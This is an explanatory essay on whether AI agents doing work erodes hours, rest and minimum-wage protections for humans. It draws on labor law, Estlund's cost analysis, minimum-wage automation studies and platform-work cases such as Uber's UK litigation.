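# Will AI Agent Labor Erode Working-Time and Wage Protections for Humans?

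## What do hours, rest and minimum-pay laws protect, and how could AI agents weaken them?

Working-time law limits how long an employer may keep people at work and gives them breaks, days off and paid leave. Minimum-wage law sets a wage floor, the lowest hourly pay an employer may offer. Both were written for human employees. Companies have begun to give some of the same work to software that needs no rest and draws no wage, which raises the question of whether these laws will keep protecting the people who still do the work.

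An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts agents with earlier AI applications, which produced one output for each human request. An agent plans, acts and adjusts over a long sequence of steps. Customer support, for example, requires an employee to open a customer's ticket, work out what went wrong, reply, and pass any software bug to the engineers. In 2026 SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, put an agent called Grok Bot to work throughout its support operation. The agent signed in to the same tools as the staff, according to *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support* (SpaceXSI, 2026). At first it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change it made. The company has since cut the cost of resolving a ticket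 to as little as 20 to 30 cents.

AI can also speed up a task without taking it from the employee. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes an adviser who used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now types a prompt. The adviser is still an employee and keeps the same rights to rest and pay. But those rights don't apply when Grok Bot closes a ticket alone, because no employee is doing the task.

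### The employment relationship

Most hours and pay rights depend on the employment relationship, the legal tie between an employer and a person who works under direction for pay. The glossary of Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, describes this tie as the condition that determines whether labor and social security law applies. The US statute defines an employee, in terms that sound circular, as "any individual employed by an employer." The definition appears next to the U.S. Congress's *Congressional finding and declaration of policy*, which sets out the law's purpose.

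Since definitions like that settle little, courts and inspectors look at how the work is actually done, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. The *Employment Relationship Recommendation, 2006*, a set of non-binding guidelines from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, lists signs of an employment relationship. The worker follows another party's instructions, must do the work in person, keeps set hours or stays available, and receives regular pay that is the main or only source of income.

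These rights are tied to employment because an employee sells time and the employer decides how to fill it, whereas an independent contractor typically sells a result and chooses how long to spend on it. The ILO's *Hours of Work Commerce and Offices Convention 1930* accordingly defines hours of work as the time when people are "at the disposal of the employer." People who cannot decide when to stop working need a rule that limits their hours. When an AI agent does the work, nobody is selling time, so there are no working hours for the rule to limit.

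### Three sets of rules

The ILO's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* was the organization's first convention. It limits work in mines, factories, construction and transport to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Governments may allow extra hours in exceptional cases of pressure, at no less than one and a quarter times the regular rate, and employers must keep a record of them. The convention does not cover managers or people in confidential posts. Much of the world was also outside the standard limits. The text allowed a 57-hour week in Japan (60 in raw silk) and a 60-hour week in British India. A convention binds only the states that ratify it. Office work, where an agent like Grok Bot operates, was not covered until the 1930 convention, which set the same eight- and 48-hour limits.

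The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 (FLSA) sets a minimum wage and an overtime premium but does not limit the hours of anyone aged 16 or over. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Handy Reference Guide to the Fair Labor Standards Act*, covered workers must receive at least $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum since July 24, 2009, and at least one and a half times their regular rate for every hour beyond 40 in a week. Someone on $8.00 an hour who works 44 hours earns $320 for the first 40 and $48 for the other four. Each week is counted separately, so an employer cannot avoid overtime by averaging a long week with a short one. The Act does not require meal breaks, rest periods, holidays or paid vacation, and it exempts many executives and professionals. States may give workers more protection.

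The European Union's *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003), known as the Working Time Directive, requires member states to cap the working week at an average of 48 hours, including overtime, normally measured over a period of up to four months. Workers must also have 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, a further 24 hours of unbroken rest each week, a break when the day exceeds six hours, and at least four weeks of paid leave, which employers may not replace with pay while the job lasts. Night workers' normal hours may not average more than eight in 24. States may exempt managing executives and others who set their own hours. The Directive does not set rates for regular or overtime pay, as the background paper *The EU Working Time Directive* notes.

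US federal law requires employers to pay extra for long hours, while EU law limits the hours themselves. This difference matters once AI agents are available. An American employer who wants a 41st hour of work from an employee compares the overtime premium with the cost of using another worker or an agent. A European employer whose employee has reached the limit must give the work to someone else or to an agent.

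### What the rules are for

The Directive's first purpose is to protect workers' health. Its preamble cites research showing that long periods of night work can damage workers' health, and it states that health and safety at work "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations." Software can run all night without harm, but human employees need the same amount of sleep whether they work alongside people or AI agents. Health is therefore no reason to limit an agent's hours, but the agent's ability to work continuously does not justify longer hours for people.

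A second purpose is to make up for workers' weak bargaining power. When the US Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women in 1937, Time's *Chambermaid's Day* quoted the Court's opinion on the exploitation of workers who are "in an unequal position with respect to bargaining power." The U.S. Supreme Court (1945) applied the same reasoning to the FLSA in *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil*. A bank employed a night watchman for almost two years without paying him overtime. More than two years after he left, it offered him the $423.16 it owed if he signed a release of all further claims. He signed, then sued for the equal sum that the Act adds as damages, and won. The Court held that employees cannot sign such rights away, because an employer could otherwise take advantage of a worker who needs the wages promptly.

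An agent has no wages to bargain over, but an employee whose tasks it could take has less bargaining power than before, at least where the employer can credibly threaten to switch. Protecting workers who have little bargaining power is one purpose of hours, rest and minimum-pay laws. That purpose seems to matter more for everyone whose job the employer could plausibly automate, whether or not they are replaced.

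The overtime premium was also meant to create jobs. In *Overnight Motor Transportation Co. v. Missel* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress had used "financial pressure" to spread employment when many people had no work. Suppose an employee earns $20 an hour and the work takes 50 hours a week. The last ten hours cost $300 as overtime but only $200 if a second person does them at the same rate, so the employer saves $100 by hiring, leaving aside the fixed costs of doing so. If an AI agent can do that work for $50, the premium still discourages overtime, but the work goes to the agent instead of a second person.

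Agents damage this purpose more directly than the other three, because its mechanism depends on the next cheapest option being a human. The aim is still just as relevant. In the preamble to the ILO's *Forty-Hour Week Convention, 1935* (1935), the delegates called it desirable that workers share in the benefits of "rapid technical progress" and called for a continuous effort to reduce hours.

The last purpose is to stop employers from competing by lowering standards. The U.S. Congress found that substandard labor conditions amount to "an unfair method of competition." The preamble to the ILO Constitution extends this idea to countries, stating that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions hinders others that want to improve theirs. Both passages concern competition between employers of people, where the purpose still fully applies. A firm that uses agents has not undercut the standard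 in this sense, since nobody there works for less than the minimum. But its competitors may feel the same pressure, and they have the same motive to ask for relief as a factory owner whose rival runs a sweatshop.

Machines have always done this, and replacing a worker with a machine breaks no labor standard. Power looms never had a day of rest, and few people would say that they weakened the law on hours. But the practical importance of the gap depends on how much human work AI agents take over and how quickly, which the example of looms does not settle.

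### Three routes of erosion

"Erosion" can mean several things here, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Loss of coverage means that people protected by the law do less of the work, even though the rules stay the same. At SpaceXSI, for example, support tickets rose by 175% and the company hired nobody, though it estimates that it might otherwise have hired 200 people. No employee lost a right, but up to 200 jobs that would have carried those rights were never created. Layoffs are easier to see. *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026) reports that Uber cut jobs in favor of AI.

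Examples from single companies reveal little about the scale, and the broader figures are modest so far. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 275 service and support leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% had cut human agents because of AI, by 16.7% on average. If the organizations were all the same size, that would be about 3.5% of the jobs across the sample. But a question about cuts misses hires that never happened, and the SpaceXSI case consists entirely of those. The best evidence would compare the hours employees work in a given occupation with the amount of work completed. If output grows while employees' hours fall, and the employer has not moved the work to contractors or abroad, coverage is shrinking.

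Loss of compliance means that people the law covers do not get the hours limits or pay it grants them. Missel, the employee in the 1942 case, was a rate clerk at a trucking company. For most of his time there he earned a flat $27.50 a week, and he worked an average of 65 hours a week according to the surviving time records. The company reasoned that it owed him nothing more because a 65-hour week at the 1938 minimum of 25 cents an hour, with overtime then starting after 44 hours, came to only about $18.88. The Court held that the overtime premium applies to the wage actually paid. Dividing $27.50 by 65 gives a regular rate of about 42 cents an hour, so the company owed him another half of that rate for each of 21 overtime hours. That comes to roughly $4.44 a week, which the Act doubles as damages.

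A present-day counterpart would be an employee who checks an agent's output at home in the evening without recording the time, if the law counts that time as work. Misclassification, which means treating a legal employee as self-employed, belongs here too because the law already covers that person. Payroll data alone will not reveal such cases. The FLSA requires employers to record the hours worked each day and each week, so an investigator can compare those records with login times, messages and the employees' own accounts. To tie a shortfall to AI, the investigator would also need to show that it appeared or grew after the employer began using agents.

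The rules change when legislators, regulators or courts weaken the protection itself. Congress did this in the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, which relieved employers of FLSA claims for much of the time employees spend walking to their workstations and preparing for work. According to PolicyRisk's *Congressional Findings and Declaration of Policy*, Congress reasoned that courts had read the FLSA against long-standing custom and that the resulting back-pay claims could bankrupt businesses. EU governments can make a smaller change at any time. According to the consultancy Arletti Partners, they may let individual workers agree to exceed the 48-hour weekly average, though those workers keep their rest periods and annual leave.

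Changes to the text of a law are the easiest to document, since anyone can compare the old version with the new, but their cause is harder to establish. The federal minimum wage reached $7.25 in 2009, long before AI agents, and AI isn't needed to explain why it didn't rise in the years that followed. Blaming agents for a weaker rule would call for evidence that lawmakers or lobbyists gave competition from AI as their reason. They could draw on the FLSA, in which Congress declared that it meant to eliminate substandard conditions "without substantially curtailing employment or earning power." An employer could argue that a wage floor that drives work to machines substantially curtails employment.

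## Do these laws apply to AI agents, and does the gap encourage replacement?

Laws on working hours and pay do not apply to AI agents. The law treats an agent as software that someone buys or runs, so no maximum working week, rest period or minimum wage applies to it. The FLSA's definition of an employee and the ILO's signs of an employment relationship can hardly be read to cover agents, since both are based on a human being who works for a living.

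An AI agent is not a legal person, the status that allows a human being or a company to own property, make contracts and sue. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a startup founder who, instead of hiring a small team, gives market research to one agent, the product prototype to a second and the investor pitch to a third. The agents might break a website's terms of service, infringe a patent or mislead investors, and Kolt notes that it is difficult to hold the founder liable for what the agents did on their own. The founder's position under labor law is much simpler, because nobody earns overtime when the agents run through the weekend.

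Legislators can regulate what software does without making it a legal person. Kolt cites laws in California and New York that refer to the risk of an advanced AI model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, such as extortion or theft. A legislature could presumably limit agents' running time in the same way, or set a minimum price for their work. But since an agent has no health to protect, supporters would have to defend a limit on running time as a way to keep work for people.

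### What would a minimum wage for agents measure?

An inspector enforces a minimum wage by dividing a worker's pay by the hours worked and comparing the result with the legal minimum, but neither pay nor hours means much for an AI agent.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that agents can work on several jobs at the same time. Suppose an agent handles 60 support tickets at once and resolves them all in an hour. An inspector could count one hour, because one program ran for an hour, or 60 hours, because it spent an hour on each ticket. The company could also run 60 copies with one ticket each, without customers noticing a difference.

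An agent's speed makes an hourly minimum even less useful. At 25 cents a ticket, close to SpaceXSI's lowest cost, an agent that resolves 60 tickets an hour brings in $15 an hour, so a $15 minimum wouldn't raise its price. An employee who earns the same $15 and resolves six tickets an hour costs $2.50 a ticket, so the agent could comply with the minimum and still cost a tenth as much per ticket. The speeds are invented, but any large difference in speed has the same effect.

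A regulator could set a price per task instead, but would then need a separate price for every kind of task. It could also charge for each hour of human work that the agent replaces, but someone would have to estimate how long a person would have taken. That estimate goes out of date when people start using AI themselves, as L'Oréal's advisers have. A union contract that prices synthetic work in a single industry only has to cover that industry's tasks.

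If a minimum wage applied to AI agents, an agent's "wage" would go to the company that owns it, so the rule would set a minimum price for software. If the government collected the money instead, the rule would be a tax. Either version might protect human employees by making agents more expensive, but neither would pay those employees directly.

Chiu and colleagues built a simulated gig platform with no price floor, where AI models bid for jobs over many rounds. When the models could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another, prices kept falling, and the models spent less time training to improve their skills. In a comparison of eight models, the one with the largest market share won its jobs at an average of 55% of the posted budget. The simulation reproduces the kind of undercutting that wage floors are meant to prevent among employers of people, but no people took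 part, so it does not measure any effect on human wages.

### The cost of a post that never closes

An agent's unlimited hours are most valuable in work that goes on day and night. If a help desk must always have one person on duty at $15 an hour, straight-time wages for the 168-hour week come to $2,520, however the employer divides the shifts. The rules on hours determine how many people the employer needs and how much it pays beyond those wages.

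| How the employer covers 168 hours at $15 | People needed | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40-hour weeks, wages only | 4.2 | $2,520 |
| 40-hour weeks, with 7.65% US employer payroll tax | 4.2 | $2,713 |
| 48-hour weeks with four weeks' paid leave, as under the EU rules, wages only | 3.8 | $2,730 |
| Two people at 84 hours each, with US overtime, wages only | 2 | $3,180 |

The 4.2 people are four full-time employees and a fifth who works one eight-hour shift a week. At the EU's 48-hour average weekly limit, the post needs 3.5 people, or about 3.8 with cover for their leave. That cover adds $210 a week.

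In the last arrangement, each person earns $600 for the first 40 hours and $990 for the other 44. The EU limits forbid this as a regular schedule, and in the US the overtime premium makes it $660 more expensive than hiring enough people to avoid overtime. An employer who hires those extra people pays no premium, so overtime law adds nothing to the $2,713.

If an agent can do the whole job for $500 a week, including any human checking, the employer saves $2,213. If $15 is the market wage, only $193 of that saving, or about 9%, comes from avoiding payroll tax, the only legal cost involved. The employer would save the other $2,020 even in a country with no labor law.

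The law's share of the saving is larger if $15 is the statutory minimum and the employer could otherwise hire people for $12. Wages would then be $2,016 without the law, and the wage floor and payroll tax together would account for $697 of the saving, a little under a third. The agent would still cost only a quarter as much as people working without any legal protection.

The law changes the employer's choice only when the agent's price falls between the cost of employees without the legal charges and the cost with them. With a market wage of $15, that range runs only from $2,520 to $2,713 a week. At $2,600, for instance, the agent is $113 cheaper than employees if the employer owes payroll tax and $80 more expensive if it does not. If the agent's price halved every year, it would pass through the range in less than six weeks.

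The 7.65% payroll tax is a narrow measure of what employing someone costs. *What Should We Do After Work?* (2018), by the law professor Cynthia Estlund, puts payroll taxes for social insurance, including workers' compensation and unemployment insurance, at 18% to 26% of base salary. At 26%, the employees in the example would cost $3,175 a week. An agent's price would take four months to fall from $3,175 to $2,520 if it halved each year, but more than two years if it fell by 10% a year. How much the legal costs matter therefore depends heavily on how fast agents get cheaper.

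The payroll tax's effect on automation also depends on who bears it. Economists generally assume that employees do, through lower wages, in which case abolishing the tax would raise pay and do little to discourage automation. Estlund calls the evidence for this mixed. The assumption also fails at the minimum wage, where employers cannot lawfully cut pay to offset the tax. The payroll tax is therefore most likely to encourage replacement in the lowest-paid jobs.

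The wider tax system also favors machines. Estlund cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for the view that the US tax code "subsidizes capital relative to labor." For an agent, the size of this advantage depends partly on how the firm pays for it. A business can generally deduct both wages and a monthly software fee from its taxable profit, so income tax treats the two much alike, though payroll tax applies only to wages. Rules that let a firm deduct the cost of equipment quickly are a more direct subsidy, but a firm that rents an agent does not own the servers. The server owner receives that benefit first, and the customer shares in it only if the owner lowers its price.

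### Estlund's argument

Estlund starts from fissuring, the replacement of a firm's own employees with contractors, agencies or franchisees. She argues that the same three forces drive both fissuring and automation. Technology allows firms to specify and monitor work from a distance, or to do without the worker. Competition puts firms with high costs at a disadvantage. And employees cost firms much more than their wages, through both predictable expenses, like payroll tax and overtime, and unpredictable ones, like harassment lawsuits. Estlund's *Automation and Job Loss* quotes the investment banker Steven Berkenfeld, who describes chief executives asking whether they can automate a job, then outsource it, then give it to an independent contractor, with hiring an employee as "the last resort."

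Fissuring lets a firm avoid only some of these costs. The contractor's workers still have to live on what they earn, and the firm may still suffer if they are harmed. A series of worker suicides in 2010 at Foxconn, the manufacturer that assembled Apple's phones, damaged Apple's reputation even though Apple did not employ the workers. Foxconn later planned to replace most of them with robots. Estlund calls automation the "ultimate exit" because it removes the worker along with the legal duties.

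This complicates labor advocates' usual remedy for fissuring, which is to try to make large firms responsible for more of the people who work for them indirectly. If a court holds that McDonald's employs its franchisees' staff, or that Uber employs its drivers, the company can no longer avoid the cost by rewriting a contract, so replacing the workers becomes somewhat more attractive. Estlund describes this effect as modest and says the remedy may work as intended where automation is impossible or too expensive. The same rule could therefore protect home care workers but speed up the replacement of people who answer emails.

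She proposes deciding what workers should have separately from who should pay for it, but does not conclude that governments should remove workers' protections. An employer should bear a cost when doing so gives it a reason to treat people better, or when only the employer can provide the protection. Otherwise, charging the employer mainly discourages it from employing people.

| Protection | Who should bear the cost, in Estlund's scheme | Reason |
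|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Employer | It controls many of the hazards |
| Protection from discrimination and retaliation | Employer | Liability deters misconduct |
| Limits on hours, fair scheduling | Employer | It sets the schedule |
| Getting the job back after family leave | Employer | Nobody else can hold the job open |
| Pay during family leave or vacation | A broader tax base | Charging employers discourages hiring |
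| Health insurance | A broader tax base | The employer did not cause the need |
| A living income for low-paid workers | Shared between employers and the public | Very large wage increases would cost jobs |

Employers remain responsible for working-time limits, even though the limits raise the cost of human labor. Estlund openly accepts this, writing that a society that decides what counts as decent work should enforce the decision "knowing and even intending that some jobs will be lost." For paid leave, by contrast, employees under the EU rules in the help-desk example would keep their four weeks off, but public funds would cover the $210 a week. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Work in an Age of Fissuring and Automation* briefly makes the same division, separating rules on safety, hours and discrimination from health coverage and paid leave.

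In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Charlotte Alexander lists a basic minimum wage among the duties that Estlund would leave with employers, but Estlund's own position is more qualified. She accepts moderate increases, but notes that raising the federal minimum to a living wage would mean increases of as much as 75% in some places. She would rather cover part of the gap between the two through tax credits or wage subsidies.

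Health insurance offers a partial test of whether employers avoid costs of this kind. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, requires larger employers to offer coverage or pay a penalty, but only for employees who work at least about 30 hours a week, so an employer can avoid both by cutting hours. One study that Estlund cites estimated that between half a million and a million more people ended up in part-time jobs they did not want. Other studies found limited effects or could not establish any, so the evidence for large-scale avoidance is suggestive at best.

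### How much would cheaper employment help?

Labor standards have social benefits that don't appear in an employer's accounts. Estlund herself says that every one of these laws might make sense for society as a whole, either because it makes the economy work better or because it is fair. A rest period that prevents an accident benefits the employee, their family and anyone else who would have been hurt, while the employer mostly sees the cost of covering the break. So a rule that makes an agent look cheaper is not necessarily a mistake.

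Removing the standards might not save many jobs. In the help-desk example, abolishing payroll tax would close 9% of the cost gap with a $500 agent. Abolishing both payroll tax and the wage floor would close less than a third of it, even if pay dropped to $12. The employees would be worse off and the agent would still be cheaper. This is a good reason not to weaken hours or pay rules in the hope of competing with software on price.

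The same arithmetic counts against Estlund's milder plan, at least as a way of saving jobs. She concedes that "there is much to be said for" the objection that legal costs matter only at the margin, but answers that the speed of automation matters even if its direction is fixed. Slower change gives people time to learn new skills and governments time to build support for new institutions.

On the assumptions above, the plan would delay the replacement of one post by anywhere from six weeks to a couple of years. Different jobs would reach the critical price at different times, so it could delay some replacements every year, and a two-year delay would matter to someone close to retirement. The plan would also extend health coverage and paid leave to people who have no employer. That benefit looks more reliable because it doesn't depend on the price of agents.

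Some supporters of the early US minimum wage welcomed the loss of jobs at inefficient firms. They expected customers and workers to move to better-equipped competitors that could afford higher pay. Economists can partly test that expectation by studying several decades of minimum-wage increases.

### What happened when minimum wages rose

Rising labor costs and falling automation costs predictably encourage employers to replace workers, but the size of the effect is much less obvious. Andrew Puzder, then a fast-food chief executive, said of the two trends that "this is not rocket science." Estlund reports a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that existing technology could automate 73% of the working time in hotels and restaurants, and low wages were one reason it had not done so.

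Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used US household survey data from 1980 to 2015. They looked at people with no more than a high school education and scored each occupation by how routine its tasks were:

routine task intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

Routine tasks follow a repeated sequence that a machine can copy. Manual tasks, such as driving a taxi, are less predictable, and abstract tasks require judgment. Occupations in the top third of the scores counted as automatable. Lordan and Neumark measured how the automatable share of low-skilled jobs in each industry and area changed with the minimum wage, allowing for lasting differences between areas and yearly national changes.

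The elasticity was −0.10, so a 10% increase in the minimum wage went with a 1% fall in the automatable share, which would take it from about 30% to roughly 29.7%. In manufacturing the elasticity was −0.18, and the share of older workers in automatable jobs fell most sharply. Low-skilled people who had been in automatable jobs were also more likely to be out of work in the period after an increase. Lordan and Neumark found some evidence of better opportunities for higher-skilled workers.

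The economists Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan studied a similar question using employment data for individual occupations from 1999 to 2009. Their summary, the Chicago Fed's *Does Automation Always Lead to a Decline in Low-Wage Jobs?* (2019), compares cashiers with food preparation workers, who often work in the same places for similar pay. After a 10% increase in the minimum wage, cashier employment fell an average of 2.3%, while food preparation employment showed no clear change. Across all low-wage occupations with a high share of routine mental tasks, employment fell 0.9% after one year and 1.3% after two.

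Total low-wage employment, however, did not measurably fall. Other jobs appeared, especially ones dealing with people, and most of the workers who lost routine jobs found new ones at only slightly lower pay. Aaronson and Phelan suggest several explanations. A store that installs self-checkout needs someone to help customers use it. A café that replaces its cashier with an ordering app has room behind the counter for another barista. Production may also shift to firms that already use more machinery, much as the New Deal supporters hoped. Aaronson and Phelan are not sure that the new jobs will last. Their later paper, *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (2020), found that low-wage automation had sped up since the financial crisis and spread to routine manual jobs.

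Both research teams inferred automation from the kinds of jobs that disappeared, without observing any machines. Two other studies have more direct evidence. Dai and Qiu found that business sites' technology budgets rose by an average of $10,328 to $66,808 a year in the first three years after a large state minimum-wage increase. Employment fell slightly, and by more at sites with stronger incentives to automate.

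*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) links records of robot imports to US Census data on manufacturing from 1992 to 2021. Its preferred method compares similar firms on opposite sides of a state border, where minimum wages differ but local business conditions are much the same. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. If 100 in every 1,000 factories would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would do so after such an increase.

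Employers can buy more machines without employing fewer people overall. California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers at large chains was a much bigger increase than most earlier ones. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimated its effect on employment in 32 ways. For every 10% that wages rose, the estimates ranged from a 2.9% fall in employment to a 2.6% rise. The median across 27 earlier state increases was a 0.2% fall. Workers also left their jobs much less often, which saves employers some of the cost of hiring and training replacements.

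Together, the studies make it fairly likely that higher wage floors have encouraged firms to automate routine work, but they give little support to the idea that the total number of low-wage jobs falls much as a result. I would be careful about extending the second finding to AI agents, because the jobs that made up for the lost ones in Aaronson and Phelan's data mostly involved dealing with people, and Grok Bot already does customer support, which also involves dealing with people.

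### Does the same thing happen with AI?

Studies so far measure whether AI is replacing people but do not isolate the effect of a wage floor. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied payroll records for millions of US workers (Fortune, 2026). They found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% in relative terms after generative AI tools spread in late 2022. According to the summary in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), employment of more experienced workers was broadly stable and wages changed little.

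*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no sign that industries or firms that used more AI were posting fewer jobs. This is compatible with a fall in entry-level openings, because Liu and Webber counted all the postings in a firm or industry, and an increase in other openings could have offset the fall.

*Payrolls to Prompts* cites research that found large declines in freelance job postings for writing, coding and other work exposed to AI. A client who hires a genuinely self-employed writer generally owes no minimum wage, overtime premium or employer payroll tax, so freelance work should have been relatively safe if avoiding those costs were the main reason for turning to AI. Clients evidently had enough other reasons to switch. Legal costs may still add to the incentive where they apply, but the freelance evidence fits the help-desk arithmetic, in which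 most of the saving comes from the low price of the software.

Labor law can also make replacement more expensive by restricting dismissals. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) tests this in a simulated labor market that starts with 250 positions. AI workers cost 70% as much as people and apply for jobs several times as often. Their arrival raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points and left 12.2 fewer people in work, even though firms expanded to 312 positions. Banning dismissals reduced the loss to 5.0 people. The ban protected people who already had jobs, but AI workers still won openings that human applicants would otherwise have filled.

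The model's results depend on the 70% figure, which is an assumption. The most informative study of real firms would repeat the border comparison with AI agents instead of robots. If call centers on the side with the higher minimum wage adopted agents sooner than similar ones across the border, the difference would measure how much of the replacement is due to the minimum wage.

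## What does platform work show about avoiding labor law with new technology?

Platform work is paid work assigned through an app or website, such as delivery, driving or online data tasks. About 43 million people in the European Union do it (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Companies such as Uber direct the work through software but treat the workers as self-employed, so limits on hours, minimum wages and pay for waiting time do not apply to them. Courts and legislators have been responding for about ten years, and the results are the best recent evidence of what happens when a new technology lets companies get familiar work done outside labor law. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because humans still do the work on platforms.

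### One shift, two hourly rates

Suppose a courier logs in to a delivery app for 10 hours, spends 6 of them on deliveries and earns $108. The company can advertise $18 an hour because it pays only for time on jobs. Over the whole shift, the courier earns $10.80 an hour before expenses, and $8.80 after spending $20 on fuel and repairs.

If the courier were an employee with a $15 minimum wage, and all ten hours counted as work, the company would owe at least $150. Five such shifts add up to 50 hours logged in but only 30 on jobs. An American employee at that minimum wage would earn $825 for the week, including overtime for the last ten hours, while the courier earns $540. In the EU, working 50 hours every week would exceed the 48-hour average limit. The company counts only the 30 hours on jobs, so by its count the courier works part-time and is well below both the overtime threshold and the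 EU limit.

Some couriers earn far less than the one in this example. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the French minimum wage.

Unpaid waiting also gives the company a reason to have more people logged in than it needs, since customers get faster service at no extra cost to the company. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UK driver who said "it doesn't cost Uber anything to have every one of us on the road."

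Self-employed plumbers aren't paid for waiting by the phone either, but they set their prices, keep their customers and decide how to do the job. A company that wanted to control those things used to need supervisors, and a worker with a supervisor looked like an employee. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, price or end people's work, lets a company exercise that control without a supervisor. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, notes that such systems increasingly perform managers' functions, such as allocating tasks, pricing each one and evaluating the work.

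That control also weakens the company's legal position. The ILO lists following another party's instructions as one sign of an employment relationship, whether a person or software issues them. If the software controls the courier as an employer would, calling the courier self-employed is misclassification. The European Commission estimates that about one in five platform workers in the EU are misclassified. By that estimate, most of the others are either already employees or lawfully self-employed, and better enforcement of employment status would not help those who are lawfully self-employed.

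### What Uber's drivers won in the UK

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, who drove for Uber in London, brought a test case for the minimum wage and paid leave. In the UK, those rights belong to "workers," a category that includes employees and some self-employed people who personally do work for a business that is not their customer. Uber argued that it was only a booking agent, that each driver made a contract with each passenger, and that drivers could work as much or as little as they wanted. An employment tribunal sided with the drivers in 2016. Uber lost three appeals, the last in the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021).

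The judges pointed to five facts. Uber set the fares, imposed the contract terms, and logged drivers off for ten minutes if they turned down too many trips. It also used passengers' ratings to warn and eventually drop drivers, and it kept drivers from building up their own customers. In practice, a driver could earn more only by working longer. The Court also refused to treat the written contract as the starting point, because the law exists to protect people who have little say over such contracts.

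The ruling also held that the tribunal was entitled to count as working time all the time a driver was logged in, within the licensed area, and ready to accept trips. By that measure, the courier's shift would count as ten hours of work instead of six.

Uber responded to the Supreme Court ruling by offering drivers the minimum wage and holiday pay, but not for time spent waiting between trips. Aslam and Farrar objected in Computer Weekly's *Uber classifies drivers as workers after Supreme Court ruling* that the Court had granted these rights "from log on to log off." Four years later, Binns and colleagues found that Uber still paid drivers only for trips and the drive to each pickup.

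They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and used data protection law to obtain Uber's records on 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips. From 2020 to 2024 the drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition of working time and £15.98 on the tribunal's. The gap implies that roughly 46% of logged-in time went unpaid. Even £15.98 was above the UK minimum wage, which stayed below £12 throughout those years, but drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of it. On Uber's definition, average pay was so far above the minimum wage that the minimum would rarely have raised what drivers earned.

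Drivers' waiting time grew after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. This system sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. From the year before the change to the year after, real hourly pay fell 3% on Uber's definition but 14% on the tribunal's. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying passengers. Binns and colleagues do not claim that the new pricing caused this, since demand and the number of drivers changed too. Their sample is also small relative to the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and drivers who ask a campaign group to retrieve their data may have more complaints than most.

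Even so, the case is a clear example of loss of compliance, because the drivers won on both questions and Uber implemented only the ruling that cost it less.

### California and New York

California tried a stricter test of employment. Under Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), in force since January 2020, a business must treat a worker as an employee unless it can show that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Uber would struggle to show that driving passengers is outside its usual business.

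Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt app-based drivers from AB5. Voters approved it in November 2020, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The measure gives drivers some benefits and guarantees them 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and completing it. With a $15 minimum wage, the guarantee is $18 for each hour spent on jobs. The courier in the example would be guaranteed $108 plus a payment for mileage, which is what the courier already earned.

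Proposition 22 changed the rules. The link between the new business model and the weaker law is unusually clear, because the companies that used the model paid for the campaign.

New York City set a pay floor for delivery workers while leaving them self-employed. The floor started at $17.96 an hour before tips and took effect in December 2023, after lawsuits by delivery companies delayed it by several months. It covers time spent waiting for orders. Companies could instead pay about 50 cents a minute for delivery time alone, a rate high enough to make up for typical waiting time. On the ten-hour shift, either method comes to about $180.

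| Rule applied to the ten-hour shift | Hours that count | Least the company must pay | Per logged-in hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, no pay floor | None | Whatever the contract sets ($108 here) | $10.80 |
| $15 minimum wage, job time only | 6 | $90 | $9.00 |
| Proposition 22 formula with a $15 minimum | 6 | $108, plus mileage | $10.80 |
| $15 minimum wage, all logged-in time | 10 | $150 | $15.00 |
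| New York City's first courier rate | 10 | About $180 | About $18 |

An employee whose waiting time does not count as work has a lower pay guarantee in this respect than a self-employed courier in New York. Most of the legal disputes have been about employment status, but which hours count may matter more for pay.

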